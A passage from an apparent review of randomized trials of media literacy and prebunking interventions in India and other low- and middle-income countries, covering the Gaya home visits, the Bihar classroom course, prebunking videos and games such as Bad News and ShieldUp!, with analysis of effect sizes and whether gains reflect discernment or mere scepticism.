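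Any gain in Gaya may have faded before it was measured, because nobody tested people's skill until two weeks after the visit. Fewer than 5% got either of the two questions wrong in a check at the end of the visit, but those questions were about stories the interviewer had just corrected, so they tested whether people remembered the correction rather than whether they could judge a new story. In Uttar Pradesh, people rated the headlines in the same interview as the tips and there was still no effect, so fading cannot explain that result. Guess and colleagues found that the gain in the online Indian group had disappeared by the second round a few weeks later, while in the United States a smaller gain remained after about three weeks. In Lahore the gain held for at least a month.

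Another possibility is that people in Gaya never used the tools again, which Badrinathan did not measure. The test was a paper survey that asked people to judge each story, so the tools would have helped only if people had already looked up the same stories. Someone who had learned to search for a picture, and would do so when it mattered, might score the same as someone who had forgotten the visit. The Lahore lesson taught signs that people can see or hear in the message, so the test was much closer to what they had learned. A fairer test for Gaya would have given people a phone and some time, and recorded whether they searched as well as what they concluded.

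The training may have been too short, but an extra half hour of explanation is unlikely to be enough. The Lahore lesson was shorter than a full home visit, and it worked for some people once it included feedback on their own mistakes. Much longer training might work, and the best test of that is the 14-week classroom course that Amar and colleagues ran in Bihar.

### Party loyalty in Gaya

The training in Gaya affected BJP supporters differently from everyone else. Trained people who did not support the party recognised 0.277 more of the six false stories that favoured the BJP than untrained people did, while trained BJP supporters recognised 0.135 fewer. Because 68% of the participants supported the BJP, these effects almost cancel out in the overall average. The pattern was similar for stories that harmed the BJP, but too weak to distinguish from chance.

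A backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken. Badrinathan attributes this to motivated reasoning, the habit of judging claims by whether they suit one's own side. Elections strengthen party loyalties, and the training included corrections to political stories. At the time, party workers and election officials were also knocking on the same doors several times a day, so people may have thought the interviewers also had an interest in the result.

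The training clearly worked less well for BJP supporters than for non-supporters, and it may have made them worse at the task. After adjusting for differences between interviewers, non-supporters gained 0.254 of a story and BJP supporters lost 0.130, a gap of 0.384. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.07 for the loss among BJP supporters, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

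The other participants' improvement may not reflect greater skill either. As Badrinathan acknowledges, calling a pro-BJP story false also suits people who oppose the party. The training may have made both sides more partisan without teaching either much.

Guess and colleagues looked for the same effect during the same election and did not find it. The tips did not work better or worse on headlines that suited people's party in either of their Indian groups. One difference is that their tips were general, while the Gaya flyers corrected particular political stories. In Lahore, the gains were smaller for political news, but the training did not backfire. The Gaya result comes from one city in a tense month, so it does not show that training usually provokes party supporters. It is still a good reason to keep party politics out of the examples, at least in a short lesson from a stranger, and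 to avoid teaching in the weeks before a vote.

### Results from other poorer countries

Some media literacy programmes have worked in poorer countries, contrary to some summaries of this research. In *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions At Countering Misinformation In The Global South?*, Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024) searched for every randomized trial in low- and middle-income countries up to November 2023 and found nine programmes tested in 14 countries. Four had positive effects, two had no effect, and three had mixed results. None did harm on average. The table lists them.

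| Where | Who took part | What they got | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 5,316 English-speaking Facebook users | A text message a day for five days | Better discernment and less willingness to share false stories, still present after 7 to 11 weeks |
| Nigeria | 470 undergraduates at one university | An eight-week course | Better discernment and sharing, measured straight afterwards |
| Kenya and Nigeria | 10,531 people recruited through Facebook adverts | Ten tips, shown once | Better choices about what to share, measured straight afterwards |
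| India, online | Mostly graduates | Six tips, shown once | Better discernment at first, gone within weeks |
| India, Uttar Pradesh | Mostly rural voters | Six tips, read aloud once | No effect |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1,891 people aged 18 to 30 | A four-minute video of a journalist giving tips | No effect |
| India, Gaya | 1,224 phone owners | A home visit | No average effect, opposite effects by party |
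| Pakistan, Lahore | 750 people in low- and middle-income areas | A video, with or without feedback | Gains with feedback, among men and skilled users |
| 16 countries, rich and poor | 34,286 people recruited online | Four tips, shown once | Better discernment overall, but no effect in the poorer countries |

The people who benefited were mostly used to reading and to the internet. They were university students, graduates on survey panels or Facebook users who had answered an advert. The four tips in the 16-country trial had no effect in the poorer countries, even among people recruited online. No programme in the table produced an average gain among people who clearly had little schooling. The Lahore trial came closest to testing people with low digital literacy, and those with the lowest scores showed no reliable benefit.

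Counting positive and null results like this gives equal weight to a trial with 470 students and one with 10,531 Facebook users, and it does not distinguish a precise estimate of no effect from an uncertain one. The programmes also had different goals. The trial of ten tips in Kenya and Nigeria, for example, measured only what people said they would share. The count is enough to refute the claim that nothing works, but a funder cannot use it to estimate a new programme's chance of success.

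Blair and colleagues also conclude that longer training is no better than shorter training. The evidence is thin, because they class only two of the nine programmes as intensive. The single visit in Gaya had no average effect. The eight-week course in Nigeria did have one, although its students were probably easier to teach. They also describe the Lahore gains as short-lived. In the 2021 version of that study, however, the effect was as large after four to six weeks as after one, and the average effect that had disappeared 15 months later was on beliefs about a different subject.

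The programme with the best evidence of lasting effects is the Kenyan text message course. One version covered misleading arguments, another covered how false messages play on people's feelings, and a third combined the two. All three worked, and the one about feelings worked best. This fits Blair and colleagues' view that people need both skills and a reason to use them. In principle, an interviewer or a recorded message could teach people to pause when a story makes them angry or afraid, without any reading. But the Kenyan participants read English and used Facebook, so a spoken version would need testing on people who don't.

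Support for media literacy training goes well beyond the evidence for it. In April 2023, Blair and colleagues asked 138 officials, aid workers and researchers how they would divide money among 12 ways of countering misinformation, and those who specialised in poorer countries gave the most to media literacy. Blair and colleagues recommend short, cheap training just before events that attract misinformation, such as elections. That may suit people who already read news online. For people with low literacy or little experience of the internet, it would repeat the kind of training that failed in Uttar Pradesh, and would do so near elections, when party loyalty interfered with training in Gaya.

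## Repeated classroom teaching in Bihar

Governments that teach verification in schools usually spread the lessons over weeks or months, but researchers have mostly tested training that lasts an hour or less. Amar and colleagues ran the Bihar trial to find out whether longer training works. The closest earlier test was of a six-week course for social media users in Nigeria. Participants recognised fake news better than a control group and shared more accurate articles. Amar and colleagues give that result little weight because of doubts about the sample size, attendance, and whether trained people passed the lessons on to the control group.

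The Bihar Information and Media Literacy Initiative (BIMLI) produced the largest gains of any trial described so far, among teenagers who mostly did not use the internet.

### How the researchers set up the course

The course ran from November 2023 to March 2024 with a rural development agency of the Bihar government, known locally as Jeevika. The agency already ran lending and farming programmes in the villages, largely through women, and families trusted it. It lent the researchers 100 community libraries in 32 districts. The libraries had seats and blackboards, which many public schools in Bihar lack. The researchers chose about six villages within three kilometres of each library so pupils could walk or cycle to class after school.

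Jeevika's staff visited homes with a child in grades 8 to 12 and offered a free course of four sessions with a government certificate, which they described as useful for a future career. The staff did not know which course each village would get. After 20 to 25 families in each village had signed up, 13,592 pupils in all, the researchers randomly assigned each village to a course on misinformation or one on English. Pupils found out which course they had at the first session.

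Before the draw, interviewers also gave each pupil a question that tested third-grade reading in Hindi, and replaced pupils who got it wrong or could not promise to attend all four sessions. Only 11.5% of the pupils owned a phone and 19% used the internet, so the trial is a good test of the course for people with low digital literacy. It doesn't show whether the course works for people with low literacy, because the researchers excluded teenagers who could not read a simple passage.

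School officials had warned that public school teachers were overworked and often absent, so the researchers hired their own teachers. DataLEADS, a media literacy organisation in Delhi that helped to write the curriculum, received 400 applications and chose 50 after interviews and a two-day training. Those chosen included school teachers, journalists, professors and fact-checkers. Each taught the same six to nine classes throughout. They followed timed lesson plans and used posters and printed examples, with almost no digital equipment.

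| Session | What pupils learned | Local material |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What misinformation is | What counts as misinformation, where it appears, and how it harms health and causes violence | Vaccine rumours and doctored pictures from Indian WhatsApp groups |
| 2. Bias and critical thinking | Why people favour what they already believe, and how news outlets slant stories | The Indian news media, including the scapegoating of minorities |
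| 3. Sources, checking and sharing | How to judge a source, check a claim, and decide whether to pass it on | Reverse image search, WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" tag, Indian fact-checking sites |
| 4. Vaccines and talking to family | Why vaccines matter, and what to do when a relative spreads something false | Role play with an older relative, memory games |

The third session covered the same tools as the home visits in Gaya, but few of these pupils had a phone to practise on. The rest of the course relied on questions anyone can ask about a message. Does it try to stir up emotion? Do I believe it only because the sender belongs to my community? Who would know whether it is true? For a health claim, the teachers suggested asking the ASHA worker, a government-employed community health worker. That check needs neither a phone nor the ability to read, so it would suit many adults the trial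 did not include.

Each session began with a review of the earlier ones. Pupils took home a summary sheet and an assignment, such as writing a story or discussing the lesson with their family. In one exercise, a pupil played a parent who repeats a false health claim at dinner, and another had to answer without being rude, which is hard where children learn not to contradict their elders.

To keep pupils coming, Jeevika's local staff reminded families before each class, monitors made surprise visits, and pupils got notebooks, pens and snacks as well as the certificate. Pupils attended 2.97 of the four sessions on average, and 52.7% attended all four. Attendance was similar in both groups except at the third session, when 74% of the pupils on the misinformation course came, compared with 67% of those learning English. Girls came more often than boys, perhaps because the library was one of the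 few safe places they could go after school. Attendance might be lower in an ordinary school course, since a 2022 survey of Bihar's public schools found only about half of the enrolled pupils present on the day of the visit.

### What changed

In the weeks after the last session, interviewers returned to the pupils' homes and reached 12,008 pupils. They asked them to rate the accuracy of eight health statements on a four-point scale. The four false statements were that cow urine cures Covid-19, papaya leaves cure dengue, phone towers cause cancer, and exorcism treats snake bites. More than half of the untrained pupils believed the snake bite claim. The true statements were that seat belts reduce injuries, the Covid-19 vaccine is effective, handwashing prevents infection, and smoking causes lung cancer.

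About four months after the course, interviewers phoned a random sample of the households and spoke to 2,059 pupils and one parent or guardian of each. All the effects in the table are intent-to-treat.

| Outcome | Weeks after the course | About four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true health statements from false ones | 0.32 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Telling true political news from false | – | 0.31 SD |
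| Willingness to share true statements and not false ones | 0.21 SD | – |
| Telling reliable sources from unreliable ones | 0.21 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Health preferences, such as less reliance on traditional healers | 0.21 SD | – |
| Behaviour against misinformation | No effect | – |
| Awareness of misinformation and bias | No effect | – |
| A parent or guardian: telling true health statements from false ones | – | 0.27 SD |

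Teachers had discussed two of the eight statements in class. Without those two, the first gain is 0.27 SD instead of 0.32, so most of the gain does not depend on pupils remembering the right answers. For pupils who attended all four sessions, the researchers estimate a gain of about 0.4 SD, assuming the benefit grows evenly with each session.

The same results look larger as percentages. The Social Science Research Council's *Mercury Project Findings*, a summary by the trial's funder, reports gains of 35% in discernment and 27% in "sharing discernment". These percentages are relative to the control group's average score, so trained pupils did not get 35% more answers right. The Wire's *Can Media Literacy Help Battle Misinformation*, an article by Amar, reports the second figure as pupils being 27% less likely to forward questionable health claims. But sharing discernment is the gap between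 willingness to share true and false statements, and nobody observed what pupils forwarded.

The study included two tests that came closer to real behaviour. Pupils entered a lottery for a magazine subscription and chose between a serious Hindi newspaper and an entertainment title. They could also volunteer as "truth ambassadors", who would help local government counter rumours in a crisis. The course had no overall effect on these choices. Most pupils already gave the most favourable answer to both, leaving little room to improve, and choosing a newspaper is a weak sign that somebody checks messages.

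Amar and colleagues report that the course made boys, but not girls, more willing to act against misinformation. Badrinathan told Stanford Social Innovation Review that speaking up has different social consequences for girls, which is a plausible explanation. The gap between boys and girls is clear on the questions about attitudes, but on the two behavioural tests it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Girls and boys gained equally in discernment, unlike in Lahore, where the training made women more doubtful of true stories.

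Trained pupils were no more willing than other pupils to correct a friend. In the later phone survey, interviewers asked pupils what they would do if someone they knew told them something false. Among trained pupils, 30% said they would show the person how to check, compared with 22% of other pupils, and 17% said they would mainly stress that it was false, compared with 35%. Showing someone how to check, if pupils actually do it, may be a more polite way to stop a rumour in a family where the young defer to the old.

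The awareness questions mostly asked pupils about ideas from the second session, such as confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits one's beliefs. Trained pupils did no better on these, and slightly worse on how news outlets slant stories. The ideas are abstract, and the session had taken place at least two months earlier. Pupils could evidently get better at judging statements without being able to explain the theory, so a final quiz on definitions would have made the course look like a failure.

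### Skill or scepticism

Amar and colleagues measure discernment as the difference between the combined rating of the four true statements and that of the four false ones. This is a version of the gap H − F, which can grow merely because people become stricter.

In the first survey, belief in the false statements fell by 0.50 SD and belief in the true ones by 0.08 SD. In the phone survey, belief in false health statements was 0.33 SD lower than in the control group. Belief in true ones was 0.06 SD lower, a difference that could be due to chance. For political news, the differences were 0.31 SD for false statements and 0.01 SD for true ones. The whole gain therefore came from rejecting false statements.

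That pattern could arise without any gain in skill, because nearly everyone already believed the true health statements. Suppose untrained pupils believe 95% of the true statements and 55% of the false ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of the ability to tell true from false) of 1.52. If they become strict enough to believe only 40% of the false ones, with d′ unchanged, they will still believe 90% of the true ones. The gap between the two rates grows from 40 to 50 points.

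The Bihar results do not fit this explanation well. In the example, belief in true statements falls by about 0.24 SD and belief in false ones by 0.30 SD, a ratio of four fifths. The ratio would still be about half if the pupils had started out believing 99% of the true statements. In Bihar it was about a sixth in the first survey, and close to zero for political news. The calculation is rough because the trial used four-point ratings, but it suggests that most of the gain was real discernment. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could calculate d′ and c properly.

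Amar and colleagues argue that where people are too trusting, a slight rise in scepticism is acceptable if their judgement improves. Their pupils started out trusting almost everything, true or false. Established Indian news outlets also spread falsehoods, and during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan some broadcast video game footage as real combat. The researchers add that the drop in belief in true statements was small in absolute terms and was no longer detectable after four months.

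The last point is weaker than it sounds. The estimate hardly moved, from −0.08 to −0.06 SD, but the second survey was about a sixth of the size and could not detect an effect that small, so it is unclear whether the drop faded. The more serious objection is that doubt does harm where most messages are true, as in the earlier example of 1,000 messages. The true statements in Bihar were about vaccines, seat belts, smoking and handwashing, and people who start to doubt those will be worse off. Trained pupils also put slightly less trust in government health leaflets and in doctors on television.

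Still, the harm seems slight. Trained pupils were more likely than others to consider vaccines safe, probably because the fourth session taught them about vaccines directly. A programme that copies BIMLI could reduce the risk further by including practice on true messages, which the feedback in Lahore lacked.

### From health to politics, and from pupils to parents

The lessons avoided politics because the state government was a partner. India's general election took place between the two surveys, and the phone interviewers asked about political stories that had gone viral during the campaign. Trained pupils did better on these by 0.31 SD, about as much as on health, and were no more doubtful of the true stories. This is good evidence of transfer from one subject to another, and it is consistent with the course having taught general questions to ask about a message.

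The researchers also found no sign that party loyalty affected the results, unlike in Gaya. They could not ask pupils' families how they voted, so they asked 1,664 local leaders which party each sub-caste in the village supported and assigned families to parties on that basis. This rough measure could miss a real difference. The results may also differ from Gaya's because of age, or because nobody corrected a political story in front of the pupils.

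Parents and guardians of trained pupils were 0.27 SD better at telling true health statements from false ones, about the same gain as the pupils, although they had attended no classes. The improvement again came from judging false statements (0.28 SD), with no change on true ones. Amar and colleagues suggest that pupils discussed their homework at home and left the summary sheets where others could see them.

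This may be the most useful finding for reaching adults with little schooling. The typical mother had between one and five years of school, and the typical father between six and nine. The phone interviews did not require them to read. Surprisingly, the lesson did not weaken as it passed from child to parent. But in households with one phone, some parents may have overheard the child's interview or asked the child for the answer. A repeat of the study could avoid this by interviewing the parent first, and alone. The researchers could reliably detect the spread only for health statements, so it is uncertain whether parents learned anything they could use on other subjects.

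### What could go wrong when others copy it

BIMLI combined a curriculum, repetition, lively teachers, classmates and a trusted agency, and the trial cannot show which of these mattered. Pupils who attended only one session made no detectable gains, those who attended two got better at judging statements, and health preferences changed only after three. But pupils chose how often to attend, and the most motivated probably attended most. These results are a reason not to cut the course to a single session, but they do not prove that two would be enough.

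The two courses also had different teachers. Those on the misinformation course were mostly better educated and from the city, while many of the English teachers were local. Good teaching alone is unlikely to have changed what pupils believed about cow urine, so the difference casts little doubt on the main result. But it matters for a ministry that would use its own staff. The researchers put the full cost at about $4.84 a pupil, or under $1 with existing school teachers, but they have not tested the cheaper version. They warn against assuming that the course would work as well in ordinary public schools.

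The pupils were probably easier to teach than average, because their families had chosen to enrol them, they could read, and they lived near a library. Their villages had about 1,700 households on average, compared with 440 in the villages outside the sample, and were more likely to have paved roads and electricity. More than 95% of the parents in both groups said they would enrol their child again, and about a quarter of those gave trust in Jeevika as the reason. An organisation that villagers do not know might have trouble enrolling enough pupils.

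The English lessons could not equalise what pupils expected of the survey. After four sessions on false health claims, a teenager who hears an official-sounding interviewer mention cow urine may guess the right answer, while a pupil who took the English lessons has no such hint. The gap of several weeks before the survey, the new statements and the political stories reduce this concern but do not remove it. The researchers wanted to check whether more pupils got vaccinated, but could not get the records.

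The phone survey also reached only 2,059 pupils from calls to 4,933 households. These pupils were similar to those it missed, so the lasting effect is probably real, but whether it lasted beyond about six months is unknown.

### Adults and synthetic media

The trial did not teach adults. Badrinathan told Masih (2025), in *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social*, that children are easier to reach because they are already in classrooms, and proposed similar experiments in community centres, workplaces or over WhatsApp. Adults have jobs and settled habits, and no incentive like a school certificate to attend repeated sessions. John Marshall, a political scientist at Columbia University who was not part of the team, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that in-school training has more potential against misinformation than anything else he had seen. He named reaching adults as one unsolved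 problem. Another is persuading governments to teach the subject when their own politicians benefit from misinformation.

There is even less evidence on synthetic media. The test used short statements, without audio or video. Pupils could reject "exorcism treats snake bites" using what they knew about snake bites. Such knowledge should help against a deepfake of a famous doctor recommending a sham cure, because the claim is false whoever appears to make it. It would help much less against a cloned voice of a cousin asking for money after an accident, because the request is plausible and only the speaker's identity is false. The sessions covered doctored pictures but not cloned voices, and did not teach pupils to call the person back on a known number.

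The researchers differ on whether the result extends to AI-generated media. Badrinathan told Masih that people who learn to reason and verify can apply those skills to deepfakes. Amar, in The Wire, lists AI-generated misinformation among the open questions, along with whether the course would work in other Indian states and whether its effects last beyond four months. Amar describes the evidence more accurately. The trial's move from health to politics changed the subject but kept the same kind of statement and question. It did not test whether the skills carry over to recordings, which are a different format.

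Two projects in Brazil may answer some of this. The BIMLI researchers plan to compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools, to find out which works and why. In April, a separate team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, registered *Lab-in-the-field experiment in Brazil* (2026), with fieldwork due to end in June. That study cites the Bihar trial and examines media literacy teaching outside the classroom, so its results may be more relevant to people who have left school.

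## Prebunking with videos and games

The Bihar course took 14 weeks and required a teacher and a library. A prebunking video can last 19 seconds and a game five minutes, and people can use both on a phone at home. Researchers have tested them several times with Indian participants, mostly with disappointing results. Similar games did better in Indonesia and Jordan, though the players there were already used to the internet.

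### Warning, weakened example, refutation

Inoculation theory dates from the early 1960s, when the American psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as the body builds up resistance to a virus. A lesson based on this theory has three steps. For the child-kidnapping rumour, the teacher first warns villagers that somebody may soon try to frighten them with a story about strangers stealing children. The teacher then plays a weakened version of the rumour, perhaps a clumsy voice note. Finally, the teacher points out that the speaker names no witness and relies on fear to get people to forward the message. When the real rumour arrives, listeners should have both a motive to resist it and an argument against it.

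Persuasion researchers have long studied inoculation theory. The World Bank paper *Find the Fake* (Dugas, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of older experiments in which inoculation had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations and resistance to persuasion faded after two weeks.

A lesson can prepare people for one particular falsehood or for a technique that many falsehoods share. The Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden began with a single falsehood, a fake petition. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Prebunking* describes how people who had heard a warning were more critical when they later saw the petition, which had "signatures" from Charles Darwin and the Spice Girls. But somebody has to predict a falsehood to prepare people for it this way. That is feasible for a rumour that returns every few years, or for familiar fears about a vaccine before a vaccination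 campaign, but much harder for a newly invented falsehood.

Van der Linden and others therefore moved to teaching people to spot manipulation techniques, such as appeals to fear or fake experts. One lesson can then cover many subjects, but learners have to recognise the technique in messages on topics the lesson didn't cover. Honest messages also appeal to fear and expert authority. A flood warning ought to frighten people, and a health worker may well repeat what a doctor said.

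Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and found appeals to authority in about 65% of them and appeals to emotion in about as many. Most of these claims were false or misleading, and the study had no matching collection of true messages, so the figures don't show that either technique is a sign of falsehood. The lesson they later tested included a reminder that a persuasion technique does not prove a message false.

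### Five comic videos for Indian viewers

*Countering Misinformation in India through Prebunking* describes the largest test of the idea in India. The research team made five humorous videos starring a well-known Indian influencer, each about one technique:

- spoofing, or posing as a trusted source
- decontextualization, such as attaching a new story to an old photograph
- the perfect solution fallacy, or rejecting something useful because it does not solve the whole problem
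- emotional manipulation
- scapegoating

Four studies tested whether viewers got better at identifying the techniques in news and social media posts: an online pilot with 547 people, two field studies with 4,272 and 1,676, and a YouTube study with 129,710. They found some significant gains but no consistent improvement.

To find out why, the team held group discussions with 33 people and ran another randomized trial with 827. Most viewers found the videos highly entertaining and useful. But the participants were not used to rating a series of social media posts, and the team suggests that this testing method, which comes from richer countries, may not suit people in India.

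Someone who has never used a rating scale may give every post the same score, or pick whatever answer seems polite. Spotting a manipulation technique is also a less familiar task than judging whether a post is true, because a manipulative post can still be accurate. Pupils in Bihar got better at judging statements but not at answering questions about concepts such as confirmation bias, so a test of concepts can miss a real change in judgement.

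The simpler explanation is that the videos taught people very little, and the size of the studies supports it. Suppose a third of the participants in the larger field study answered at random, and the videos improved everyone else's scores by 0.3 SD. The average gain would still be about 0.2 SD. With those 4,272 people split into six equal groups, one for each video and one untrained, the standard error for comparing two groups would be about 0.05 SD, so a gain of 0.2 SD would almost certainly have shown up. The unfamiliar task could explain the result only if it hid nearly all of the benefit.

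The Indian YouTube study is even harder to explain this way. *‘Prebunking’ on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2022) describes an earlier set of five videos shown as advertisements to five million people, about one million of whom watched them. The test was a single multiple-choice question. If the Indian study used the same format, its viewers had a simpler task than rating a series of posts.

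*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) gives the best average effect from that earlier study as a Cohen's h of 0.13. Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is the share of viewers who answer correctly, and p₂ is the same share among non-viewers. If half of the non-viewers answered correctly, an h of 0.13 would mean that about 56.5% of viewers did. A study of 129,710 Indians could easily detect a gap of that size. Even if the team had split them into ten equal groups, with and without each of the five videos, the standard error would be about 0.6 of a percentage point. With that precision, a statistically significant gain in the YouTube study could be as small as one or two points.

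The mixed results do not need a specifically Indian explanation either. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested six other videos in *Tune in to the prebunking network* (2025). The first three, on polarization, conspiracy theories and fake experts, all helped people detect manipulative content, but only the one on polarization improved their ability to tell it from non-manipulative content. Of the other three, on faulty arguments, only one improved this ability, and another seemed to make people distrust relevant content in general. So two of the six videos clearly worked, even with tests that the researchers considered suitable.

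In India, an unfamiliar test may have hidden part of the videos' benefit, but that benefit was probably small. A viewer who cannot spot a trick when a researcher presents a post and asks about it is unlikely to spot it in a family chat. Viewers enjoyed the videos, but that is weak evidence that they learned from them.

A further trial could settle whether the team's explanation is right by randomly assigning people to watch the video or not, and to take one of two tests. One would be the usual rating scale. In the other, an interviewer would play a forwarded recording and ask, "What would you tell your neighbour about this?" The explanation would be right if the video helped only on the second test. Checking the untrained group's answers would be cheaper. If untrained people rate manipulative and ordinary posts the same, the test may be too confusing to measure anything, and the organisers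 should replace it before spending money on a trial.

### Did *Bad News* help Indian players?

*Bad News* is a free browser game that more than a million people have played. The player takes the role of someone who spreads misinformation, and gains followers and credibility through tactics such as discrediting opponents, stirring up emotion, impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Using these tactics should make them easier to recognise.

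Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2023), in *Inoculation against conspiracy theories*, had 1,002 Indians rate the reliability of eight headlines, play the game, and then rate eight different ones. Players got better at recognising true news and at spotting false headlines that used conspiracy theories or impersonation, and improved a little on those that discredited somebody. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data with signal detection methods and still found a gain in discernment, of 0.45 SD. In most other studies of the game, players became more sceptical but no more discerning.

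Seabrooke and colleagues saw three possible reasons. The game might work better on Indians, the Indian headlines might be different, or the second set of headlines might have been easier than the first. They recruited 150 Indian nationals, reused the same headlines, and gave about half of the participants the two sets in reverse order.

Discernment did not improve. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, a standardized difference of 0.04. The Bayes factor was 0.10, meaning the results were about ten times more likely if the game had no effect than if it had an effect of the kind the test allows for. By a rough calculation, the true effect is between about −0.20 and 0.12 SD, which rules out anything near 0.45 but not a small benefit.

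The order of the headlines does not seem to explain the earlier result. Seventy-four of the 150 participants saw the headlines in the same order as the original participants. If an easier second set had produced the earlier gain, these 74 should have shown it too, and a gain of 0.45 SD would very probably have been visible even in a group that small. They became somewhat more sceptical but no more discerning.

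So the studies must have differed in some other way. Iyengar and colleagues used several interviewers and recruited through colleges affiliated with their university, and students may have tried harder or guessed what result the university hoped for. The headlines were also older by the time of the second study, which may have changed how people judged them. Neither study had an untrained control group, and each test included only two true headlines, so we can't tell which explanation is right. A funder should treat the original gain as unconfirmed.

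Both samples were also very different from low-literacy villagers in Bihar. The first consisted of highly educated, English-speaking adults. In the second, everyone spoke fluent English, 57% had it as their first language, and 55% had a postgraduate education. Seabrooke and colleagues selected people by nationality, not residence, so some may not have been living in India. Even if the game had worked for these people, the result would have been weak evidence of what a player with five years of schooling could learn from it.

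Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* teaches people a lot about false news and little about true news, and that the tricks it covers also appear in reputable newspapers. They also think that people judge headlines largely by intuition, which explicit rules may not improve. Feedback might help more. In one experiment with 2,558 people, those who did feedback exercises after the game improved significantly, but by only 0.06 SD, while those who only played the game did not improve significantly. Feedback after every answer seems worth including, as it was in Lahore, but here the game had little effect even with feedback.

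### Games made for local players

A game about Twitter followers may mean little to somebody who uses only WhatsApp, so several teams have built games for the people they wanted to reach. *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India* (Harjani, Basol and colleagues, 2023) reports on a game used in north India. *Playing Gali Fakta inoculates Indonesian participants against false information* (Facciani, Apriliawati and Weninger, 2024) reports on a test of a game that looks like a WhatsApp group. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025), from Google, describes a game about online scams in India. Dugas and colleagues, whose paper introduced the theory above, ran their game inside WhatsApp in Jordan.

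| Game | People in the trial | Result | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation game, north India | 757 | No significant effect on how reliable people found misinformation, on their confidence or on willingness to share | – |
| *Gali Fakta*, Indonesia | 1,006 from a survey panel | False headlines rated about 0.2 points less accurate on a five-point scale; no significant change for true ones | None |
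| *ShieldUp!*, India | 3,000 | Better recognition of scams; more doubt about genuine offers at first | After 21 days, the gain remained and the extra doubt had gone |
| *Find the Fake*, Jordan | 2,851 recruited through Facebook adverts | Better discernment with the full game; weaker effect with a short version | None |

Harjani and colleagues ran their Indian trial in the setting most relevant to villagers and found no benefit from the game. They attribute part of the difficulty to adapting a complex game to another culture and doing fieldwork in rural areas, and note that rural players' limited digital skills could make an online game less effective. Two of the researchers, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, are leading supporters of inoculation and had reason to hope for a better result. With 757 participants, the trial can rule out a large average benefit but not a small one.

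*Gali Fakta*, which means "dig up the facts", takes about five minutes. The player chats with fictional relatives and friends who pass on hoaxes, and decides whether each message is true. When an answer is wrong, the game explains the right one. The designers chose to have players protect their family rather than spread lies, as players do in *Bad News*, partly because Indonesia has laws against spreading false information.

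The researchers acknowledge that gains of 0.2 points are small, but it is encouraging that players' trust in true headlines did not fall significantly. There were seven true headlines, compared with two in the Indian *Bad News* studies. The researchers measured discernment as the gap between ratings of true and false headlines, so a small part of the gain might still come from players becoming stricter.

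The analysis leaves out 191 people who did not answer a question about their political views asked after the game, so the comparison is not intent-to-treat, though this probably did not change the result much. The sample is a more serious limit. About 75% had been to college or university, 82% lived in cities, and all of them had enough digital skill to sign up for an online survey panel. Facciani and colleagues suggest that players may need that much skill to learn from the game.

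Some of the game's lessons would also be of little use in a village group. In one scene, a favourite singer asks for money online, and the player should notice that the account has no verification symbol. A voice note forwarded by a cousin has no such symbol, whether it is genuine or not.

### Scams and genuine offers

*ShieldUp!* is a game about fraud. Roy and colleagues collected 31 accounts from Indian victims and based the game's scenarios on the methods fraudsters had used, such as claiming to be a bank or government official, setting a deadline, and starting with a harmless request before asking for more. The player decides what to do at each point, sees an explanation of the trick, and takes a short quiz at the end. The game takes about 15 minutes.

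Roy and colleagues randomly assigned people to play *ShieldUp!*, to spend about ten minutes watching ordinary scam-awareness videos and reading safety tips, or to play an unrelated game. Everyone judged five scams and five genuine offers, both before and immediately afterwards. The two tests used the same stories with different visuals, so people could not rely on remembering the pictures. Those who played *ShieldUp!* recognised scams better than both other groups. The researchers call its effect moderate compared with the unrelated game, and found a smaller effect for the videos and tips.

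Both kinds of training also made people more suspicious of genuine cashback and shopping offers. Programme A in the earlier example had the same effect, but here people also got better at spotting scams. Missing a discount does little harm, so a funder might accept this. It would matter more if people also began to doubt genuine calls from their bank.

After 21 days the extra doubt had gone, while the players were still better at spotting scams than they had been before the game. That would be a very good result if right, but the trial followed up only the two trained groups. Without the untrained group, we can't separate the game's effect from what people learned by taking the test twice already, or from news about scams in those three weeks. People who came back may also have been more interested than those who didn't. A repeat of the trial should follow all three groups and report how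 many people dropped out of each.

This approach could help against cloned voices because a fraudster who copies a nephew's voice still has to ask for money, usually in a hurry. A player who has learned to stop when somebody sets a deadline could resist the request without judging the voice. However, *ShieldUp!* showed its scenarios on a screen, and Roy and colleagues did not test phone calls. Real emergencies are urgent too, so a lesson would also have to teach people what to do after stopping, such as calling the nephew on his usual number.

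### The case for inoculation

Supporters can point to much more evidence than the Indian trials. Roozenbeek, who led the YouTube research, said in the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* that the effect held for "people with different levels of education". The pooled analysis by Simchon and colleagues also favoured inoculation. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second video to 375,597 British Instagram users, and viewers did better than a control group on a quiz question about manipulation.

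These results are good evidence that inoculation can work, but weaker evidence that it works for people with little schooling. Only 806 Instagram users took the quiz, and people who answer quizzes in their feed are probably more attentive than those who scroll past. A video that works at several levels of education in one country may also fail among people in another who have hardly been to school. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* reports that the impact of the company's campaign with Google before the 2024 European elections varied with viewers' education and digital literacy.

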